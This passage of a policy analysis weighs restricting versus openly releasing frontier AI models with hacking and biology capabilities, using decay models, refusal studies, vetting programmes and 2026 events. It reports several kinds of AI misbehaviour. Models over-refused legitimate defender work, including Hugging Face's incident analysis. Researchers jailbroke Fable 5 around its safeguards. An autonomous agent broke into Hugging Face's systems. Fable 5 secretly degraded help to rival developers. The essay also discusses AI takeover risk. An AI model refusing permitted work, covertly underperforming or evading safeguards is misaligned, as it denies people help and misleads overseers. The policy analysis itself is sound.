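A higher λ means a smaller loss of access time, so attackers lose less than defenders under the restriction exactly when λS is greater than λD. With ρ at 0.35, attackers lose 0.77 discounted years of access and defenders lose 0.95.

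Attackers may well get access to a restricted model sooner than defenders, because they can steal the weights or buy access under a false name, which honest defenders can't do. But a defender can openly ask the developer for access, while an attacker has to lie to get it. Nobody has measured how quickly either group gets access. Making a model free to download doesn't always help defenders either. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for running Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital is likely to have.

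### Why release may still be worse

Even when λS exceeds λD, the restriction delays the sophisticated attackers by about a year in the baseline case. It may also delay opportunistic attackers for much longer. Commey assumes that they have almost no way to find a substitute. One year after the decision, the groups then compare as follows:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute under the restriction | What immediate release would add |
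|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0% | Nearly 100 points |

Immediate release helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. Whether release does more good than harm depends on how many opportunistic attackers there are, how much damage each would do, and how much protection the extra defenders would provide. The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still adds slightly more to the attackers' side because the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders.

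The assumption about opportunistic attackers looks too strong for hacking in 2026, when open models trail closed ones by months and anyone can download them. A release like GLM-5.3 gives defenders, sophisticated attackers, and opportunistic attackers a substitute for the restricted model on the same day. After that, the advantage goes to whoever can put the model to work first. Commey varies how long each side needs to do this and finds that immediate open release with safeguards beats a defender-first window only if defenders are faster than sophisticated attackers.

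Restricting a model is hardest to justify as a defense against a state that already has an equivalent one. Restriction doesn't limit that state but may still hinder defenders, so it has to be justified by preventing misuse by others or by the danger of an irreversible release.

### The chance that a head start works

A defender-first window, which gives defenders access τ years before the public release, is meant to avoid this problem. It works for a defender who has protection in place before the release and before attackers find a substitute for the restricted capability.

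Let μ be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, so that they take 1/μ years on average. The chance that a defender finishes in a short interval dt around time t is μ · exp(−μt) dt, and the chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is exp(−λS · t). Multiplying these and adding up over the window gives

∫ μ · exp(−μt) · exp(−λS · t) dt = μ/(μ + λS) · (1 − exp(−(μ + λS)τ)),

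where the integral runs from 0 to τ. The fraction μ/(μ + λS) is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the public release never came. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release.

Suppose defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers take three months on average (λS = 4), and the window lasts a year. The chance of success is 0.111 × 0.989, or 11.0%. Extending the window hardly helps, because even an endless one would raise the chance only to 11.1%. If defenders deployed five times as fast, the chance would rise to 38%.

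With Commey's baseline values (μ = 2.5 and λS = 0.95), defenders take about five months and attackers about a year. A one-year window then has a 70% chance of success (0.725 × 0.968). A five-month window, about as long as the Mythos Preview restriction lasted, would have a 55% chance.

The formula probably overstates the chance that a defender finishes within a short window. It treats a defender as equally likely to finish in any week, including the first, but defenders need some minimum time to write, test and install a patch. It also describes only one typical defender. If each of 10,000 organisations has a 70% chance of being ready in time, about 3,000 will be late, and attackers can look for them. Commey also leaves out faulty patches and leaks from the selected defenders, both of which would lower the chance of being ready in time further.

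### Which release policy comes out best

Commey then calculates which of four policies has the greatest net benefit across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Commey repeats the calculation with narrower and wider input ranges to see how much the results depend on the ranges chosen.

| Policy | How often it wins | How often it wins with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
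| Defender-first window, then open release | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages show how much of the chosen range of inputs favours each policy, not how likely the policy is to be right. Commey picked the inputs to illustrate the model and did not derive them from data. With the narrow ranges, controlled access comes out best in only 7.7% of cases. Someone who wanted to support or oppose controlled access could get very different percentages from the same model just by changing the ranges.

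Controlled access wins 25.3% of the time when sophisticated attackers are slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% when they are fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse makes a larger difference, with controlled access's win rate ranging from 2.5% to 38.2%. In this model, who gets delayed matters, but less than how much harm amateurs would do.

Some of the wins for controlled access and the defender-first window may also come from postponing harm rather than preventing it, because the discount rate of 0.35 makes harm that arrives a year later count about 30% less.

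### The American restriction of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models days after their release: Fable 5, which the public could use with safeguards, and the less restricted Mythos 5. More than 40 security specialists signed a letter arguing that the restriction hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They wrote that the ability that had worried the government was also available in GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7. Kelley and DiMolfetta reported on 1 July that the restriction was ending (*US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026).

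The letter's argument also applies to defenders. If attackers could switch to GPT-5.5, so could defenders, and neither side would lose much. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, told Axios that companies without access to Mythos could find plenty of flaws with cheaper models (*Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, 2026). The security company Aisle found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl with its own AI tools, while Mythos Preview found one.

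The letter is more persuasive about tasks for which defenders have no easy substitute. A model that can find flaws may not be able to prove that a flaw is dangerous, or its safeguards may stop defenders from using it to do so. Attackers who use a model without effective safeguards don't face that restriction.

### The models that would not read the attack records

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had this problem in July 2026 after an autonomous AI agent broke into some of its systems. OpenAI later connected the intrusion to its internal tests of models with reduced safeguards.

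Hugging Face's security team wanted AI to analyze records of more than 17,000 actions by an intruder and work out what had happened and which passwords and keys the intruder had touched. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The company later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work (Fortune, 2026). The team instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. This let the team finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without sending any stolen credentials outside the company's systems.

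So safeguards can block a legitimate defender when help is most needed, and an open-weight model can be a working substitute. We can't tell from this case how often this happens, or how much the refusals harmed Hugging Face, since it did not report how long it took to switch models or whether the delay let the intruder do more damage. Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared, with its own hardware and staff who work with open models every day. A hospital facing the same refusals might have had to analyse the records by hand.

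Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Defenders who did this would have a very short wait for a substitute in an emergency, but only organisations that can afford the hardware have this option.

### How often safeguards block defenders

The best measurement of refusals is in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a legitimate defender, but three models refused 12.2% of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

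Models refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none of those about reading ordinary logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests.

Students who said they had permission were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who didn't mention it. They might have been asking for more sensitive things, so Campbell and colleagues removed the statements of permission from the refused requests and tried again. The refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of these requests might have succeeded on a second try with the same wording, but the result suggests that the wording mattered. There is some reason to distrust such statements, since an attacker can make them too.

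These figures are a poor guide to current models. All three models date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague or generic answers as refusals. Developers have since changed their safeguards, perhaps making them stricter for security work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work", and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates. Neither source gives a refusal rate for ordinary defensive requests, and nobody appears to have repeated the competition study with 2026 models.

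Refusals may still prevent more damage than they allow. Suppose that without safeguards, opportunistic attackers would use a model to cause $100 million of damage a year, while defenders would use it to prevent $300 million. In Commey's baseline, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and remove 13% of the model's defensive value. They would then prevent $62 million of damage a year but allow $39 million that defenders would otherwise have prevented. If they removed more than about 21% of the defensive value, they would do more harm than good.

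How much defensive value refusals destroy depends on when they happen and whether the defender can get around them, so a refusal rate doesn't measure it. A defender who rephrases a request and gets an answer a minute later has lost almost nothing. But an automated defence system may not be able to rephrase, and a few refusals during an attack might do more harm than hundreds at other times.

### Giving vetted defenders more access

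If a model can't verify what users say about themselves, the developer can check who they are. Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since 6 October 2026. The rules are in the document of the same name, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Attacking systems with the owner's permission, writing exploits | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer systems |
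| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only, with a review involving the US government |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Applicants for Defense Access prove their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have basic account security. For the Red Team tier, an organisation also needs background checks and evidence such as professional certifications or earlier test reports. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into refusals for permitted work.

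Defense Access covers the kind of analysis Hugging Face needed. But even a two-day review would be too slow once an attack has begun, so defenders have to apply beforehand. Commey suggests an emergency mode for responders the provider has already identified, with isolated workspaces and records that someone reviews afterwards.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, which has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models and is meant for most defenders. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers with public access on advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests, the Blue version completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available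 in Red, completed 95.0%.

Approval for Blue therefore makes almost no difference to the most sensitive work, because the model has learned to refuse it even without the filters. The 98% refusal rate applies to test requests that look a lot like attacks, not to Blue users' normal work. OpenAI recommends Blue for everyday tasks such as malware analysis.

Vetting could make λD much higher than λS, which is the best answer to the objection that restriction mainly hurts defenders. But vetting has to happen early. Anthropic's verification programme did not include Mythos models until 6 October, more than five weeks after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. Project Glasswing had given about 200 organisations access before then, and some of those left out had spent months lobbying Anthropic for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Defenders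 outside the project could get Mythos-level help from GLM-5.3 before they could apply for Mythos through the verification programme.

### Who is left out

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle behind these programmes, that defenders should have broad access but that access should grow with trust. Large organisations, however, can show much more evidence that they are trustworthy. An established security firm can point to its accreditations, whereas a small firm without them needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work to qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier.

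Maintainers of small open-source projects are eligible for Defense Access as individuals if they pay for a Claude plan and show government identification. Finding time to use it may be harder, since many maintainers were already receiving more reports than they could handle. In October Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free regular scans by its strongest models, along with proposed patches. It had already set aside $35 million in usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Neither measure pays volunteers to check whether a proposed patch breaks something.

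Small hospitals and water utilities often hire other companies to handle their security, so rules about using AI models to serve customers affect them too. Anthropic requires separate approval for each such service. In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* ruled out any use for outside customers, but in August OpenAI began letting companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike build its models into their services. Legal terms can also discourage small firms. An OpenAI customer that breaks the programme's rules must cover the resulting claims against OpenAI, without the usual limit on liability.

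Some criteria in the published rules could work against poorer countries, although the rules don't exclude them by name. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an organisation, including the legal environment where it operates, the risk that someone diverts the capability, and the risk that a government compels access. These concerns are sensible, but they could exclude a bank in a country with an unstable government, even though that bank may need help more than one in London. Neither company appears to publish acceptance rates by country or size of organisation, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

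Unequal access matters less for flaws in shared software, because if a large American company fixes a bug in Linux, a bank in Malawi can install the same patch for free. Unequal access matters more for locally written systems and for responding to an attack after it has happened. A country with few security specialists may also take years to use a model well, so a delay long enough for rich countries to prepare could still be too short for poor ones.

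The companies that decide who gets access also have money at stake. Commey points out that restriction protects a developer's subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer, while open release can help a developer gain market share even if others are harmed by misuse. If companies published how often they reject applicants and why, it would be easier to judge whether they are excluding the right people.

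### Whether the same is true in biology

Refusals may hinder defenders less in biology than in software. A software defender often has to carry out an attack to prove that a flaw is real, but someone who improves ventilation, stockpiles masks or tests wastewater doesn't need instructions for making a virus. If safeguards removed 3% of a model's defensive value instead of 13%, the cost in the earlier example would fall from $39 million to $9 million.

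Some biological defence needs sensitive information. Vaccine researchers study how viruses infect cells, and companies that screen DNA orders have to know which sequences are dangerous. But far fewer people do this work than defend software, and many of them already work in laboratories with biosafety rules, so a developer could vet them more easily. A two-week wait for approval would usually do little harm to research that takes years, but it could do a lot of harm during a new outbreak.

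The restriction may also hinder the people it should stop more than it hinders others. A novice who wants to make a pathogen may have few other sources of help, whereas a state with an experienced weapons programme may need little help from AI.

Nobody appears to have measured how often current models refuse legitimate biodefence work, so the 3% is a guess. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on in all three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program, so joining the program wouldn't help a vaccine researcher whose work those safeguards block.

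## Whether defences improve only when people are exposed

Defenders who have never faced a dangerous capability may have little reason to prepare for it. A hospital manager choosing between a new scanner and protection against a kind of attack nobody has seen will probably buy the scanner, but might choose differently after an attack on a nearby hospital.

The best argument that delay only postpones risk is that defences don improve until people are exposed. Hospitals learn from small attacks which of their machines are easy to break into, developers learn what their filters miss, and legislators learn where the law has gaps. If a developer withholds the capability for a year, nobody learns these things during that year. In the single-release model, k would then be close to zero, and the delay would barely reduce total risk.

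Delay might even make things worse, because the withheld capability keeps growing and eventually arrives as a larger jump. Suppose people cope much worse with big surprises than with small ones, so that the harm from a release grows with the square of the jump in capability. Four releases of one unit each then cause four units of harm in total. If a developer skips the first three and releases only the fourth model, the jump is four units and the harm is 16 units.

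### The gap between internal and public models

AI companies use their models internally before releasing them, so part of this jump may build up unseen by the public. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. The post favours releasing it soon after training, on the grounds that a model of that level posed little risk of a global catastrophe.

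The post is mainly about two dangers other than ordinary misuse. An AI might take over in pursuit of goals no human shares, or a small group might use AI to seize power. Either way, the decisive step could happen inside a company. Staff might let a model do AI research and build a more capable successor, whose goals would depend on those of the model that built it. A safety test before public release would then come too late. Delaying release would also leave outsiders knowing less about what the company has. The author thinks giving selected partners access provides few of the benefits of public release, because wide use reveals more about what a model can do and makes more people aware of it.

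A fixed delay can produce a wider capability gap if progress speeds up. Lyptus Research estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can handle doubles about every six months. At that rate, a public model six months behind the developer's best model can handle tasks half as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same delay would leave the public model handling tasks an eighth as long. Bostrom would create a gap like this on purpose, by developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing before full deployment.

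On misuse, the author argues that delaying release is good over the next weeks or months, has unclear effects in the medium term, and is probably bad in the long term. The author suggests that the medium to long term in AI might mean one to five years. Step-by-step releases help people understand the risks and let more defenders work on them. In the long run, the worst misuse may involve technologies that a future superintelligence invents, and society's general readiness for AI would then matter more than particular defences against hacking or disease.

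The post tentatively advises against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too. In July, the AI Futures Project proposed such a slowdown, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The advice also counts against rules that take effect only when a developer releases a model. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before a public release, which gives them some reason to keep a model in-house longer.

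The author admits that release has a serious downside, since other developers can use a public model to speed up their research or can distill it. But for ordinary misuse, the advice doesn't follow from the argument about the gap. A hacking model that only Anthropic's staff can use doesn't help criminals unless it leaks. Someone who worries mainly about ransomware next spring has good reason to delay a release even if development continues, and the author agrees about the short term. The disagreement is largely about which danger matters most.

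### Resilience and early practice

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use the history of software to argue for building resilience rather than denying access. They point out that people defeated the early internet worms by improving browsers and operating systems, patching faster, and paying researchers to report flaws, not by restricting access to computers. Fuzzers, which search for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs, have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download them, and they became standard tools for defenders.

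This history suggests that exposure does improve defences, but that people are harmed in the process. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that for a while, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites, and that government action might have reduced the harm. They also accept that restricting AI models might help in the short run, but they worry that a country will rely on restriction and neglect everything else. A single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could then end the restriction suddenly, and do more damage because nobody had prepared.

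Most of the remedies Kapoor and Narayanan recommend don't require exposure. They want AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders, all starting now. If a government can fund this work before attackers have the capability, the improvement is time-driven, and a delay gives it longer to take effect. However, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the US government is good at such work, because many agencies and legislators must cooperate on it, whereas the executive can impose a restriction alone. A government like that may act only after a disaster. Its defences would then be exposure-driven because of how it makes decisions, not because the defences themselves require exposure.

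In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024), who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, makes a related argument about safety practices. He thinks companies should publish rough safety commitments early, try them out and keep revising them, as they do with their products, because mature methods for managing AI risk could take decades to develop and solid evidence on some dangers may not exist until models that pose them do. The argument applies only partly to releasing models, because a company can withdraw a bad commitment but not open weights, and it can practise many of its safeguards on a model that the public can't use.

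### What the release of Fable 5 revealed

The events of June 2026 are a partial test of how much people learn from a public release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone and restored it on 1 July.

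Two months of work with testers and selected partners had improved Anthropic's safeguards a good deal before the release, without public exposure. In April, Anthropic had judged them too weak for a model of this class. At launch in June, it reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and had found none. The UK's AISI had made some progress towards one in a short test.

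The government acted because of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objected that Anthropic could not call its model uniquely dangerous and also dismiss the bypass as trivial. But both claims can be true if the bypass gave access only to routine work and the dangerous skills stayed blocked. Anthropic, which has an interest in this account, adds that government testers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

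A public release was probably not necessary to find this bypass. Amazon was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, so Anthropic could have asked Amazon's researchers to attack the safeguards in private.

The public did force one quick change. Anthropic's system card, the technical document published with the model, disclosed that Fable 5 would secretly give worse help to people developing rival frontier models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. He also reports that after an outcry, Anthropic promised within two days to make the safeguard visible and admitted to "the wrong tradeoff". But critics were objecting to a policy they had read about, so Anthropic might have heard the same objections if it had published the system card a week before the model.

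Wide use is probably most helpful for finding out which harmless requests a filter blocks. Anthropic knew before launch that its filters were too broad and estimated that they would affect fewer than 5% of sessions. But no group of testers can anticipate everything that millions of people will ask.

The release is a poor test of the argument from exposure. Fable 5 passed requests about hacking and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the public got a better programming assistant but very little of the dangerous capability. Hospitals and software vendors had nothing new to adapt to. We can learn something from the release about how safeguards improve, but hardly anything about how fast the rest of society adapts.

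### What three weeks changed

While the model was offline, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale is based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it.

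Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic promised the government it would look for security risks, work with officials on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the restrictions.

All of this happened without any known attack. A demonstration by friendly researchers was enough to prompt it, as it was for PHP's maintainers later in the year. So at least some improvement requires only evidence of a danger, not actual harm.

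It is less clear whether the suspension helped. Anthropic could have trained the new filter while the model was still online, although losing its best product for nearly three weeks must have encouraged it to hurry. Weaker models could also do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do, so removing Fable 5 protected almost nobody from that technique.

Biology is a better example of combining release with delay. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic, and then narrowed the filter. By 7 August it had cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Virology and drug development stayed blocked. Holding back the whole model until the filter was ready would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic describes the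 work as rewriting the filter's rules, consulting experts and retraining it. It could have done most of this without a public release, but releasing the model let everyone else use it in the meantime.

### What the suspension cost users

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) provides the best measurement of the suspension's downside by treating it as a natural experiment. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua measured the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) accepted within seven days.

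Access to Fable 5 raised that share by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect may have been zero. The developers also did not slow down, opening 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

This suggests that most programmers lost little, but the acceptance rate could hardly have risen, because about 93% of these developers' pull requests were already being accepted within a week before the release. In a sample that Hua examined, developers had accepted 95% of their own pull requests. Acceptance therefore shows that someone finished a piece of work, not that the work was good or difficult. Three days was also too short for anyone to reorganise their work around the new model.

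After the model came back, 27% of the group's pull requests named it, compared with 82% in the first three days. Some users may have disliked the stricter filters or new usage limits, both of which drew complaints, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026).

Hua's figures leave out other harms from the suspension. Project Glasswing's partners also lost access to Mythos 5, and only some American organisations regained it on 26 June, though Anthropic's other models stayed available. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had to find every system that called it and reroute the requests, as Greenberg Traurig advised its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Some European politicians concluded that Washington had a "kill switch" for technology they depended on. If that leads more countries to build their own frontier models,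 later American restrictions will delay fewer people.

### A preview for about 20 companies

Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 differently, starting with a small set of approved partners at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request before a launch. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and the public got access on 9 July, according to Quartz (2026). The White House denied that OpenAI had needed its permission.

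OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the preview would test whether legitimate users could still do their normal work with the safeguards on. Wide use seemed most necessary for learning this kind of thing, but OpenAI hoped to learn some of it from a few partners. Outside experts also kept attacking the safeguards during the preview. Twenty large customers can't represent the whole public, but they can find the most common problems before millions of people do.

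OpenAI objected to making this arrangement permanent because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. The preview lasted only 13 days, so it probably did little harm of this kind, but it also gave outsiders little time to prepare. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) mentions further tests by CAISI and meetings with officials before the wide release, but doesn't mention any flaws they uncovered. The preview shows that a developer can set up a small trial quickly, but it is unclear how much people learned from this one.

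### Lessons that cost too much

Defenders get many chances to learn from frequent small breaches, but few from catastrophes. If releasing a model created a hazard of 0.02 a year of an engineered pandemic, the average wait for the first one would be 50 years, and there would be an 82% chance of none in the first ten. People could live with the danger for a decade, learn nothing from it, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that it was small. Their first chance to learn might be a pandemic that kills millions of people.

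For dangers like this, people have to learn in other ways. Researchers can run trials, as Hong and colleagues did with 153 novices in a laboratory. Forecasters can warn of a capability before anyone has it. Countries can learn from harm elsewhere, as New Zealand did when it vaccinated its older residents before most had been exposed to the virus. These methods are less vivid than a disaster, and a busy hospital manager may ignore a forecast that would convince a specialist. That is a reason to make demonstrations more concrete, for instance by having a friendly team break into the manager's own network.

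The argument about jumps applies only to delays that skip releases. In the earlier example, harm rose from four units to 16 because the developer skipped three releases. If it had released all four models, each a year late, the public would have faced the same four small steps in capability, and the harm would have stayed at four units.

*Beware delaying public deployment* considers a version of this in which a developer always stays behind the public frontier and gives defenders its better models first. The author thinks this might be the best strategy against misuse in the near to medium term, but that it is expensive and takes discipline. A developer that falls behind its rivals will be tempted to skip a step. Even if it doesn't, another developer can, as Z.ai did when GLM-5.3 turned out to be far better at building exploits than the model Z.ai had released two months before.

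### How to tell time from exposure

The dispute would be easier to settle if researchers measured the same defences before and after attackers got a capability. For software, they could extend the test of running GLM-5.3 against programs as they stood on 7 April and 28 August 2026 by adding the versions in use on 18 January 2027. This would cover a period of exposure as long as the interval between the first two dates.

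Suppose the model finds 100 working attacks on the April versions, 80 on the August versions and 50 on the January versions, with 0.39 years between versions. The rate of improvement before exposure is then ln(100/80)/0.39, or about 0.57 a year, which estimates k. The rate after exposure is ln(80/50)/0.39, or 1.20 a year, which estimates k + e, so e is about 0.63. With this value of k, a year's delay would cut the accumulated hazard by 43% if the danger did not grow during the delay. If the August count had been 98 instead of 80, k would be only 0.05, and the same delay would cut the hazard by 5%.

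Other things may also have changed in August, such as the money available for security or the quality of defensive tools. To separate these from the effect of exposure, researchers could use Hua's design and follow a second set of programs over the same dates, chosen because GLM-5.3 is little use for attacking them. Improvement shared by both sets would reflect the other changes, and any extra improvement in the first set would reflect exposure. Researchers should also check, as Hua did, whether the two sets were following different trends beforehand.

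The comparison would still miss some of the effect of exposure, because an organisation, such as a water company, may buy better protection after reading about an attack on another. To measure this, researchers could ask organisations when they paid for each improvement and what prompted it. Cloudflare brought its encryption deadline forward without any known attack, whereas PHP's maintainers gave their old flaw top priority only after seeing a working attack. A few hundred dated answers from hospitals and water utilities would show which pattern is more common.

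## Complacency and wasted warnings

Some defences can improve before anyone gets hurt, but only if someone does the work. A restriction may give a water company two years to replace its old control systems, but the company may spend the time and money on something else.

### Why people may not use the time

People put off preparing for a danger that seems distant. Suppose the manager of a water company knows that a dangerous model will be public in two years. Waiting another month to replace the control systems adds almost nothing to the risk, and a pump that broke this morning has to be fixed now. The same reasoning applies next month, so the manager can make a sensible choice every month and still have the old systems after two years.

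Preventing a disaster also earns little credit. If the manager replaces the systems and no attack succeeds, customers notice only a higher bill.

Protection can encourage people to take more risks. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American rules requiring seat belts and other safety equipment had not reduced road deaths. He thought that drivers felt safer and drove more dangerously, so fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians died. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) later compared US states as they introduced seat belt laws, and found that belts saved lives, with no clear sign that drivers became more careless. Riskier behaviour probably doesn't cancel out most of the benefit of protection, but it might cancel some of it. For example, a water company that believes a restriction on AI access has removed the danger could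 connect more of its pumps to the internet.

Defenders can waste a delay by procrastinating, and they can make it harmful by taking extra risks. In the time-driven case from the arithmetic of delay, waiting a year lowers total risk from 18.1% to 11.4%. If defenders do nothing for nine months and then work at the usual rate for three, the risk is 16.2%. If they do nothing all year, it stays at 18.1%. If they also connect so many more machines that the hazard on release day is 10% higher, the risk rises to 19.7%, and an immediate release would have been safer.

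Risk-taking is much less of a problem when defenders use the delay to improve. If they improve at their usual rate all year, the extra risk-taking would have to raise the hazard by 65% to cancel the delay's benefit.

### Voters who reward relief

Politicians have the same problem with credit as the water company's manager. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) tested whether American voters reward presidents for protecting them from natural disasters. They collected data on federal spending, storm and earthquake damage, and votes for nearly every US county in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings, to see whether the president's party did better when federal spending there had been higher in the previous three years.

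Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after disasters. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points there, and it gained one extra vote for about every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes.

From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage over the next four years and about $15 in the long run. Their margin of error implies a long-run range of roughly $3 to $27, so the spending was worthwhile even at the low end. These figures are averages over the projects that governments chose, and the next project might be worth less.

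Voters may reward relief because they like receiving money, not because they are shortsighted. They responded only to relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, and ignored relief that helped everyone, such as clearing debris. If so, a government might earn more credit by paying organisations directly to prepare, but the estimate for preparedness money paid to individuals is too uncertain to show whether this would work.

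The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises 2022 research that found more support for preparedness than legislators usually assume. Both findings could be right, because a person can favour flood defences when asked about them and still not think of them when voting.

### Panic and neglect

Governments treat pandemics in much the same way. *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017) describes a cycle in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and stop once news coverage fades. The International Working Group on Financing Preparedness wrote the report with support from the World Bank and the Wellcome Trust after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The group's chair, Peter Sands, thought sustained funding would be difficult because "the mark of success is that nothing happens".

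The sums needed for preparedness were small compared with the danger. By conservative estimates, a pandemic could destroy more than 1% of the world's annual output. In countries with a reasonably good health system, better preparedness might cost less than $1 per person per year.

The International Working Group on Financing Preparedness recommended that each government complete an outside evaluation of its defences by the end of 2019, then publish a plan with costs within nine months. By April 2017, only Tanzania, Pakistan and Eritrea had worked out the cost of their plans. Governments faced no penalty for missing the recommended dates, though the group proposed some consequences, such as having the World Bank consider preparedness when deciding how much cheap finance to offer each poor country.

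### Crimson Contagion

In August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services rehearsed a pandemic with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists returning from China spread a new influenza virus, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die, according to *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a New York Times article reprinted by Pulse.

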